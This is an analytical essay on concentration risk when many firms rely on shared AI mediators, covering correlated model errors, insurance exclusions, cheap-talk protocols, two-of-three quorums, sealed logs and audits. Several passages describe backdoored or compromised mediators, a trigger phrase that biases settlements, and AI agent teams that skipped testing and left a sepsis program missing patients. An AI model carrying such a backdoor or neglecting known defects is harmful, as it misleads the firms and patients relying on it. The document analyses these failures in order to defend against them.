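With separate mediators, a failure somewhere is ten times as likely as with a single shared mediator but exposes a tenth as many agreements, so the average stays at ten agreements a year. With overlapping mediators, a failure is also ten times as likely, but it exposes as many agreements as a failure of the shared mediator would. Overlapping mediators are therefore worse than a single shared one, because they expose about ten times as many agreements in an average year.

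The overlapping arrangement resembles the web's, where each additional authority adds to every site's risk. Mediators could overlap if, for example, a payment system accepted settlement reports from any of ten approved services, even for firms that had chosen only one.

An agreement's yearly risk is roughly p times the number of mediators that can bind it. If each of the ten mediators could bind 2,000 agreements, the average agreement could be bound by two of them, and the expected number of failures would be 20. Adding mediators therefore helps only if their powers are limited, so that each new one takes over some agreements from the others instead of gaining power over all of them.

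The comparison assumes that every mediator is equally likely to fail, which may be wrong. A large operator can afford better security but is a more tempting target. If ten small, separate mediators each had a 0.2% chance of failure, the expected number of failed agreements would be 20 a year instead of ten, though one mediator's failure would still affect only 1,000 agreements. Choosing the small mediators would mean accepting more failed agreements on average to avoid a very large failure.

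### When a very large loss is worse than many small ones

If losses from failures simply added up, an average of ten failures a year would cause the same total loss in the long run whether they came singly or 10,000 at a time. To a single firm, the shared mediator and the ten separate ones look equally safe, because its own agreement has a 0.1% chance of failing either way. The firm has reason to care about the difference only if other firms' failures make its own harder to repair or survive. Much of the benefit of spreading agreements across mediators goes to others, as does much of the benefit of a certificate authority's care.

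Failed agreements take longer to repair when too many fail at once for the available lawyers and accountants to handle. Suppose they can review 500 agreements a month. If 1,000 fail at once, the work takes two months and the average pair waits one month. If 10,000 fail, it takes 20 months and the average pair waits ten. Ten times as many failures cause 100 times as much total waiting, 100,000 months instead of 1,000. Averaged over good and bad years, the shared mediator causes about 100 months of waiting a year, and the ten separate mediators together cause about ten. These figures are invented, but the Dutch government faced this kind of backlog after the DigiNotar breach.

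Insurers face a similar problem. A fault that takes €2,000 a month from a buyer costs it €24,000 in a year, so an insurer should expect about €240,000 in claims a year from ten failures. If failures are independent, a reserve of €720,000 covers 30 of them and will almost certainly be enough. If the agreements share one mediator, the insurer would need €240 million, or 1,000 times the average yearly claims, to cover the year in which the mediator fails. With ten separate mediators, €24 million would cover the failure of any one.

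Insurers already worry about correlated failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents, but excludes events that could cause widespread simultaneous incidents. A buyer with such a policy might be covered if only its own agreement failed, but not if all 10,000 did. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that WR Berkley went further and proposed excluding any claim that arises from the use of AI.

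There is little data for pricing these risks. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's view that simultaneous losses from a widely used AI system are hard to model with existing methods. A report that Kalinich co-wrote describes a hypothetical AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses, but Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this is a scenario and not a forecast. For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

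Joint failures are also worse when agreements depend on one another. A buyer with 20 suppliers can probably survive losing €24,000 on one of them. If all 20 relationships go through the same faulty mediator, the buyer loses €480,000 in one year. If that loss bankrupts the buyer, firms that never used the mediator may go unpaid.

Mediators that use different models may still fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that agents with different models and independent faults can still create a common risk if they react to each other, and react more strongly in some conditions than in others. Mediators might behave this way if they used each other's recent settlements as benchmarks, because a wrong figure from one could then influence the rest. The paper models financial agents, so applying its result to mediators is an inference.

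### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

The table of three arrangements treats the ten mediators as independent. Real AI mediators might not be, even if they had different owners and different underlying models. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled monoculture mathematically and found a danger that doesn't require anything like a crop disease. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

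If two firms hire using the same algorithm, whichever goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had its own ranking, it could often hire its first choice, because the other firm would have picked somebody else. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both relied on their own evaluators.

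This result does not apply directly to mediation because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and two pairs of firms settling separate disputes are not usually competing for the same thing. But Kleinberg and Raghavan start from an older concern that is relevant to mediation, which is that an algorithm everyone relies on can fail everyone at once.

Others think the dangers of monoculture are overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with farming should not convince anyone, and doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that one algorithm uses less information than several different ones would. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that one type of hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture poses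 no grave risk there. But a tolerable loss in a hiring market under normal conditions does not show what happens when an intruder alters a system that everyone uses.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which counts how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 mostly open models on a harder test, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

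Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the overlap expected between two accurate models. If the trend continues, better mediators will make fewer mistakes, but they will have more of the remaining mistakes in common.

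Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors can affect job applicants. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' rankings were clearly not independent.

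Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this loss of independence as a number. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To work out how many independent judges the nine were worth, Kohli divided by the same kind of factor that appears in the variance formula:

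9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

The figure for forecasting is even higher, though harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The 0.77 therefore probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had picked up the models'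 errors, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Two AI models can get the same question wrong because it is hard, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for each question's difficulty, using multiple-choice answers from the same two sources as Kim and colleagues. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

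That does not settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the calculation attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for one of their two sets of answers, which covered 72 models. In the other set, which covered mostly open models, they found that the models clustered by developer and concluded that some monoculture did exist. Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty from disagreement among people. Difficulty then explained only about 7% of the gap between the nine models' joint accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure. This approach may still miss some of the difficulty, because a question can be easy for people and hard for language models.

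The cause of a shared failure matters less to firms that depend on mediators than to researchers. If two mediators both mishandle an unusual type of contract, both sets of clients lose money, whether the contract was hard or the models had learned from the same texts. But the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to a different model can help if only some models share the blind spot, but a type of dispute that is hard for every model requires better models or human experts.

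### Choosing models from different companies

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether mixing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same statements as true or false, and measured how often both accepted a false one. If both models have the same error rate p, the chance of this is

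p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the rate of shared errors expected by chance, and the second comes from correlation. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, and when they used a different method to do this, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was small partly because the models made so many mistakes. If two models each have an error rate of around 20%, both will be wrong on about 4% of false statements by chance alone.

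When failures are rare, by contrast, correlation accounts for almost all of the chance that two mediators fail together. If p is 0.001, two independent mediators would both fail with a probability of one in a million. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the chance of a joint failure by more than a quarter, from 0.036% to 0.026%, which is still about 260 times the chance for independent mediators. This calculation uses correlations from everyday mistakes, and nobody knows whether rare, serious failures are similarly correlated.

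*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with more than two models, even accurate correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, suppose 10,000 agreements each have a 0.1% yearly chance of failing from all causes. In one arrangement, ten separate mediators handle 1,000 agreements each. In another, every pair of parties has its own mediator, but all the mediators rely on a component with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of corrupting everything. Both arrangements have an average correlation of about 0.1 between agreements and a standard deviation of about 100 failed agreements a year. But all 10,000 agreements are far more likely to fail together in the second arrangement.

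Chen also found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of the problems may have had faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers to some science questions. It found only 12 such answers, too few to rule out chance.

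### What this means for firms that rely on different brands

Using different brands of mediator protects firms against some faults but not others. If an intruder changes one mediation company's instructions to its model, clients of other companies are unaffected, even if those companies use the same model. But if the model's maker releases a faulty update, every brand that adopts it has the fault. A misconception in widely used training texts may affect even brands whose models come from different makers.

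A mediator's brand name is therefore poor evidence of independence, and the name of the model's maker is only somewhat better evidence. In Kohli's experiment, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A firm that wants an independent backup would have to compare the mediators' mistakes as well as their suppliers.

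None of these experiments measured mediation. They mostly used questions with one accepted answer, which the models often got wrong. A mediator proposes one of many possible settlements, and a serious security breach should be rare. Hale and Gratch studied mediation but tested only one AI mediator, so their results can't show whether two different ones would make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving several mediators the same invented disputes, with both sides' limits known, and checking whether the proposals are biased in the same direction. That would measure shared bias, but not the chance that one attacker could break into several mediators at once.

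## Dividing, checking and replacing a shared AI mediator

A group can sometimes avoid depending on a mediator by having its members exchange messages with each other instead. Game theorists and cryptographers have worked out when this gives the same result as a trusted mediator would. Game theorists call such an exchange "cheap talk" because the messages bind nobody.

### Replacing the mediator with messages

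Suppose three buyers want to know their combined losses from late deliveries, but none wants to reveal its own. Each buyer splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A buyer that lost 50 might use 700, 280 and −930. Each buyer then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three announcements add up to the combined loss, and no buyer has seen another's figure.

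This works only if everyone follows the procedure, since a buyer could announce a false number. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, studied how many badly behaved players a group can tolerate. In their model, up to k players may collude if they can profit from it. Up to t others may do anything at all, because nobody knows what they want. They could be saboteurs, or altruists who would like everyone to learn the secret. An arrangement is "(k, t)-robust" if the t players cannot make the others worse off and the k colluders cannot gain, even with help from the t. If a (k, t)-robust arrangement exists with a trusted mediator, n players can reproduce it through messages alone whenever

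n > 3k + 3t.

A group that fears one self-interested cheat therefore needs at least four players. If it fears a pair of colluders and one unpredictable player, it needs ten.

The way players hide and recover secrets helps explain the factor of three. To share a secret number among four players, someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each player one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point alone reveals nothing about the secret. If one player reports a false point, the other three points are still on a single line, so the group can recover the secret and identify the liar. With only three players and one false point, each pair of points gives a different line, so the players know that somebody lied but not who. Larger groups use curves that take k + t + 1 points to determine. Correcting up to k + t false points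 takes another 2(k + t) points, so the group needs 3k + 3t + 1 players.

The result assumes that messages arrive in regular rounds, that each pair of players has a channel nobody else can intercept, and that the mediator follows a rule a computer program could carry out. Under these assumptions, the players don't need to know each other's payoffs, and the procedure ends within a fixed number of rounds.

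*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) proves that with 3k + 3t players or fewer, there are games in which no exchange of messages can replace the mediator unless the players know each other's payoffs. Some games also require a punishment, a fallback that leaves cheats worse off than if they had cooperated, and some require a procedure with no fixed time limit. These are worst cases, so a small group may still manage without a mediator in other games. The table shows what groups of different sizes need. "Small error" means that a player may gain a tiny amount by cheating.

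| Number of players | What else they need | Smallest group if k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest group if k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing more | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone; small error | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography; small error | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure; small error | 2 | 3 |

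The 2006 paper describes a way to deter cheating that works even for two players. The players exchange pieces of a secret over many rounds, but in most rounds the pieces are dummies. Each round's pieces are real with probability α, and nobody can tell whether they are real until all of them have arrived. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange stops for good. Suppose a player values learning the secret alone at 5, everyone learning it at 1 and nobody learning it at 0. Withholding a piece then yields 5α on average, which is less than the 1 from cooperating if α is below 0.2. Players must know each other's payoffs to choose α, and they must not know which round is the last, because the threat to stop would not deter cheating in that round.

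Messages on the internet can be late, so a silent player may be slow or dishonest. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) showed that more than 4k + 4t players can still replace the mediator exactly, and more than 3k + 3t can do so with a small error. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proved that the 4k + 4t bound is the best possible in general. Players may also wait forever for a message. One solution is for each player to leave something like a will, which an executor carries out if the exchange never finishes. If the wills contain a punishment and the players know each other's payoffs, more than 3k + 4t players are enough for an exact replacement.

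The last row of the table assumes a public-key infrastructure (PKI), a trusted system for establishing whose key is whose. The web's system of certificate authorities is one example. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that groups which need a PKI have "essentially shifted from trusting the mediator to trusting the PKI". They suggest that people may still find a PKI more trustworthy than an intermediary, and easier to work with. The other rows assume private channels, which firms on the internet usually also set up with certificates. Firms that already know each other could avoid relying on certificates by exchanging keys in person.

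For AI mediation, the theorems remove the need to trust the operator but not the need for a good rule. In principle, two firms could jointly run a language model on their hidden limits, so that no operator could steal the limits or take a bribe. But if the model has a backdoor or favours suppliers, the joint run would reproduce that fault. The method also does not hide what the answer reveals. If the rule is to propose the midpoint of the two limits, a buyer with a limit of €40,000 that receives a proposal of €50,000 can work out that the supplier's limit is €60,000.

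### Requiring two of three mediators to agree

Firms that still want a mediator can divide its power. Suppose three mediators handle each dispute and terms take effect only if at least two agree. Each mediator has a yearly chance p = 0.001 of being compromised or faulty. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single mediator.

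Now suppose that a tenth of each mediator's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a bad update to a model they all use. The common cause has a yearly chance of 0.0001, and each mediator's separate failures have a chance of 0.0009. The chance that at least two fail is now roughly

0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is still ten times better than relying on one mediator, but 34 times worse than the calculation for independent mediators suggested.

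Adding mediators barely helps, because the common cause would affect the new ones too. With seven mediators and a required majority of four, separate failures would defeat the majority about twice in 100 billion years, but the common cause would still defeat it once in 10,000 years. If the common cause accounted for a twentieth of each mediator's failures instead of a tenth, the risk would fall by nearly half, which no number of extra mediators could achieve.

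A larger panel can be wrong more often than a smaller one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI systems that vote and sometimes enter a shared state in which each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose this state makes each voter wrong 80% of the time. A majority of three voters is then wrong 90% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 98% of the time.

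Engineers have long known how to build computer networks that keep working when fewer than a third of the machines fail. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that this method assumes machines fail independently, an unsafe assumption for AI systems from the same model family. It proposes choosing panels of AI systems partly by how often their members have failed together. *TRUST* (2026), a plan for auditing AI services, likewise suggests using auditors from different model families. This helps only to a degree, because models from different companies also share many errors. Firms also may not know which models they are relying on. Reid and colleagues note that a firm can't see which model a counterparty uses unless the governing agreement requires disclosure.

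Giving copies of one model different inputs can make them behave differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs when each agent received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Gemini also improved, but Haiku made the same choice every time. Varying the inputs helps when agents need to spread out over several tasks, but it would not correct a misconception that every copy shares.

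Three AI mediators will rarely propose exactly the same settlement, so firms also need to define what counts as agreement. For a sum of money, they could take the middle proposal, which would be €50,000 if the mediators suggest €48,000, €50,000 and €51,000. A single corrupt mediator then can't move the result outside the range between the two honest proposals. Settlements with many clauses have no obvious middle, and somebody would have to decide whether two drafts mean the same thing.

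Dividing the decision also creates more places where secrets can leak. If all three mediators hold both firms' limits, the yearly chance that at least one fails is about 0.3%, and an intruder has to break into only one to steal the limits. The firms could avoid this by splitting their limits into pieces, as the three buyers did, but the mediators would then have to calculate together, which is slower.

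### The case for a single mediator

A single mediator can concentrate its security spending, while dividing the same budget among three could make each less secure. Suppose the single mediator has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. If the three fail independently, requiring two of them to agree is still safer unless each one's yearly chance of failure rises above about 1.8%, or 18 times as high. If a tenth of their failures share a cause, the limit is about 0.8%. The spending argument for a single mediator is therefore fairly weak for preventing false settlements but much stronger for protecting secrets, since a thief can choose the least secure of the three.

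A single mediator can also treat similar disputes alike, which lets firms predict roughly what it will propose. If several firms compete for the same delivery slots, it can consider all their needs together, while separate mediators might promise the same slot to two firms.

Experiments support the point about seeing everything at once. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users requests that competed for a shared resource. Either one AI agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table shows Claude Opus 5's average results as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. The separate agents in these results could message each other. In the clinic, an outcome counted as a success only if the urgent patient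 got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to make way.

| What users shared | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Messages often arrived too late. In 94–99% of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. The computing budget was also a problem for large teams. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to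 25%.

Simple rules fixed much of this. In the clinic, the separate agents beat the coordinator once they had clear instructions about when to book and whose information to act on. For group orders, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% without the block.

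The separate agents resemble firms that negotiate through their own AI agents, and the coordinator resembles a mediator that serves them all. This makes the experiment a practical counterpart to the theorems about replacing a mediator with messages, although the theorems show what players can achieve by following a designed procedure, and these agents mostly had to improvise. The coordinator was honest in every run, so its better results don't show how much damage a compromised one could do. No run had several mediators checking the same dispute.

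*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why several agents may check less carefully than one. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had two incompatible goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight others. With the most capable model tested, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two older models, the gaps were only about one and five points.

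The main reason seems to be that each agent looked after its own part and none took responsibility for the whole program. Teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for this behaviour, 84% of the average gap disappeared. This explanation worked less well in a second task, recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

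Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anything, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

The sepsis teams had divided the work instead of repeating it, so a panel of three mediators might avoid the problem if each handled the whole dispute without seeing the others' proposals. If the mediators worked in sequence, the second might assume that the first had checked the facts. Either way, someone needs to be clearly responsible for investigating when the proposals differ widely. These suggestions are inferences from the experiment, which did not involve mediation.

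### Commitments that no single operator controls

Sun and colleagues want to remove the mediator's power to cheat. They favour decentralised commitment devices, which use cryptography and many independent computers to hold parties to their promises. The best-known example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs as written because no single operator can change it. In the delivery dispute, the supplier could deposit money in a smart contract, which would pay the buyer whatever amount the agreed procedure set. They point out that such devices already work in markets with billions of dollars at stake, where people constantly try to exploit them. Most of the authors worked for blockchain organisations, so they had an interest in the approach.

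If an AI model calculates the settlement, the smart contract needs a way to verify that the operator ran the right model. A cryptographic proof can do this, but in 2023 producing one made small models such as GPT-2 run about 10 to 20 times slower, and today's leading models are vastly larger. A proof would show only that the operator ran the agreed model, not that the model was sound or that the firms had given it truthful information.

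The method that requires less work is to accept the result unless somebody challenges it, and to penalise cheats. Sun and colleagues call this "optimistic" and warn that it fails when the potential gain far exceeds the penalty. Losing a €100,000 deposit will not deter someone who can steal €20 million. They cite an attacker who exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a person or an AI program can already submit an answer to the UMA Optimistic Oracle, which reports real-world events to smart contracts. Anyone then has 48 hours to challenge the answer, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on it. This delays the result but lets people correct the AI. The process works best for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a delivery arrived on time. It would work less well for setting the amount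 of compensation, since a challenger could hardly prove that €48,000 was wrong.

### Which certificate safeguards could carry over

Most safeguards developed for certificates have a possible equivalent for AI mediators, but few of these equivalents are in use. Reid and colleagues propose several for AI agents that deal with each other across organisations, a setting similar to mediation but not the same.

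| Safeguard | Where people already use it | Status for AI mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval before terms bind | AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator and Adri | In use |
| Public or shared log | Website certificates | Proposed by Reid and colleagues for AI agents |
| Outside audit | Certificate authorities | Joint testing proposed by Reid and colleagues |
| Prompt incident notice | Certificate authorities | Shared reporting proposed by Reid and colleagues |
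| Time to cancel or challenge | UMA's 48-hour window | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |
| Substitute named in advance | Websites with a backup authority | An inference from the certificate record |

### What a log could and could not prove

A log of settlements need not reveal their terms. For each dispute, the mediator could save the firms' submissions, its instructions, the model version and the final proposal in a file, and publish only the file's hash in the log. If the firms later disagreed, they could give the file to an arbitrator, who would recompute the hash and compare it with the logged one. A match would prove that nobody had changed the file since the mediator logged its hash.

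The sealed file should also contain a long random number. A firm's limit is probably a round figure, so without the random number an outsider who knew the rest of the file could hash every plausible limit until one matched. eMudhra's keys were similarly easy to find because there were so few possibilities to try. The mediator could also seal each firm's confidential submission separately, so that a buyer could open its own without exposing the supplier's.

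Such a log could help with several of the faults described earlier. If an intruder changed the mediator's instructions on 3 March, the log could show which settlements came before and after the change, provided the recorded version included the instructions. If a mediator falsely reported that a firm had agreed to something, the firm could find an entry it didn't recognise, much as a domain's owner can find a forged certificate. For this to work, each entry would need a label that only the firm could recognise, and payment systems would have to reject agreements missing from the log. As with certificates, people would also have to check that the operator showed everyone the same log.

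But a log cannot show that the terms were fair, because a biased settlement would also have a valid entry. An entry also does not prove that the operator used the model version it names. An arbitrator could rerun the dispute with that version, but a different answer would prove little unless the operator had also recorded the settings that make the model's answers repeatable. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about signed records, which show that an organisation vouched for an account of events but not that the account is true.

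### Audits and incident notice

An outside auditor can look for the unfairness that a log misses, because the auditor could see both firms' limits in many disputes. Suppose, as before, that sound proposals centre on the midpoint between the limits, with a standard deviation of €5,000. In a random sample of 400 disputes, the average would have a standard deviation of

€5,000 / √400 = €250.

A fault that lowered every proposal by €2,000 would be easy to detect because the shift would be eight times the expected variation. The auditor would need to open only 400 of the 60,000 sealed files, which limits how many secrets are revealed.

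A sample is much less useful against a backdoor that takes €15,000 each from 1% of buyers. The backdoor lowers the average by only €150, well within normal variation, and the sample would contain about four affected disputes. Checking all 60,000 disputes would reveal far more. If sound proposals follow a bell curve, about 80 ordinary ones would fall at least €15,000 below the midpoint, and the backdoor would add about 300. A program could do this check without showing the files to a person, but secrets could then leak from the program too.

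DigiNotar's auditor never made surprise visits. An auditor of AI mediators should randomly select disputes to review after the mediator has sealed the files, so that the operator cannot prepare the sample. Reid and colleagues also recommend that organisations test their agents together, including tests with one agent deliberately compromised, because some faults appear only when the agents interact.

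Prompt notice matters because a faulty mediator keeps producing bad settlements. In the example where a fault costs buyers €20 million a month, each day's delay adds about €670,000. DigiNotar did not disclose its false certificates for nearly six weeks. A contract could require the mediator's operator to notify every client within, say, 24 hours and to list the affected versions and dates, so that firms could identify which of their settlements were affected. The reporting that Reid and colleagues propose would also alert other organisations, whose services may use the same model.

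The operator has one good reason to delay publishing the details of a fault. If a particular phrase makes the mediator favour whoever uses it, publishing the phrase would invite others to try it. The operator could stop issuing settlements immediately, tell its clients why, and publish the phrase after repairing the model.

### Naming a substitute and reopening terms

Firms that have to leave a mediator need to move to the same replacement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two players who delegated to different mediators did no better than if they had both defected. A contract that names a substitute in advance solves this problem and makes the threat to leave more believable. A large mediator whose clients can move easily would be simpler to abandon than Symantec was.

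The clause naming a substitute mediator should say who decides that the first one has failed. If either firm could declare a failure, the one that expected to lose would do so. A notice from the operator or a finding by a named outsider would be harder to abuse. The firms should also ask which model the substitute uses, and test the substitute on an old dispute while the first mediator is still working. If 10,000 pairs of firms name the same substitute, it may be overloaded when they all switch to it at once.

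The time allowed for reopening terms depends on which faults it is meant to catch. Reid and colleagues suggest cooling-off and cancellation periods for valuable agreements, with named arbitrators and rules of evidence. A few days would be enough for a firm to catch an agent that had exceeded its spending limit, but not a backdoor that stayed hidden for six months. For hidden faults, the period could start when the operator announces the fault instead of when the firms settle. A buyer might have 90 days from the notice to ask for a review, but no more than three years from the settlement, so that suppliers could eventually treat it as final.

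With an unrestricted right to cancel, a buyer could agree on a price, wait to see whether the market fell, and cancel if it did. The clause could therefore limit reopening to settlements that the incident notice covers, and the firms could leave part of the money with a third party until the cooling-off period ended. Waiting for that money would hurt a small supplier every time, even if the mediator never failed.
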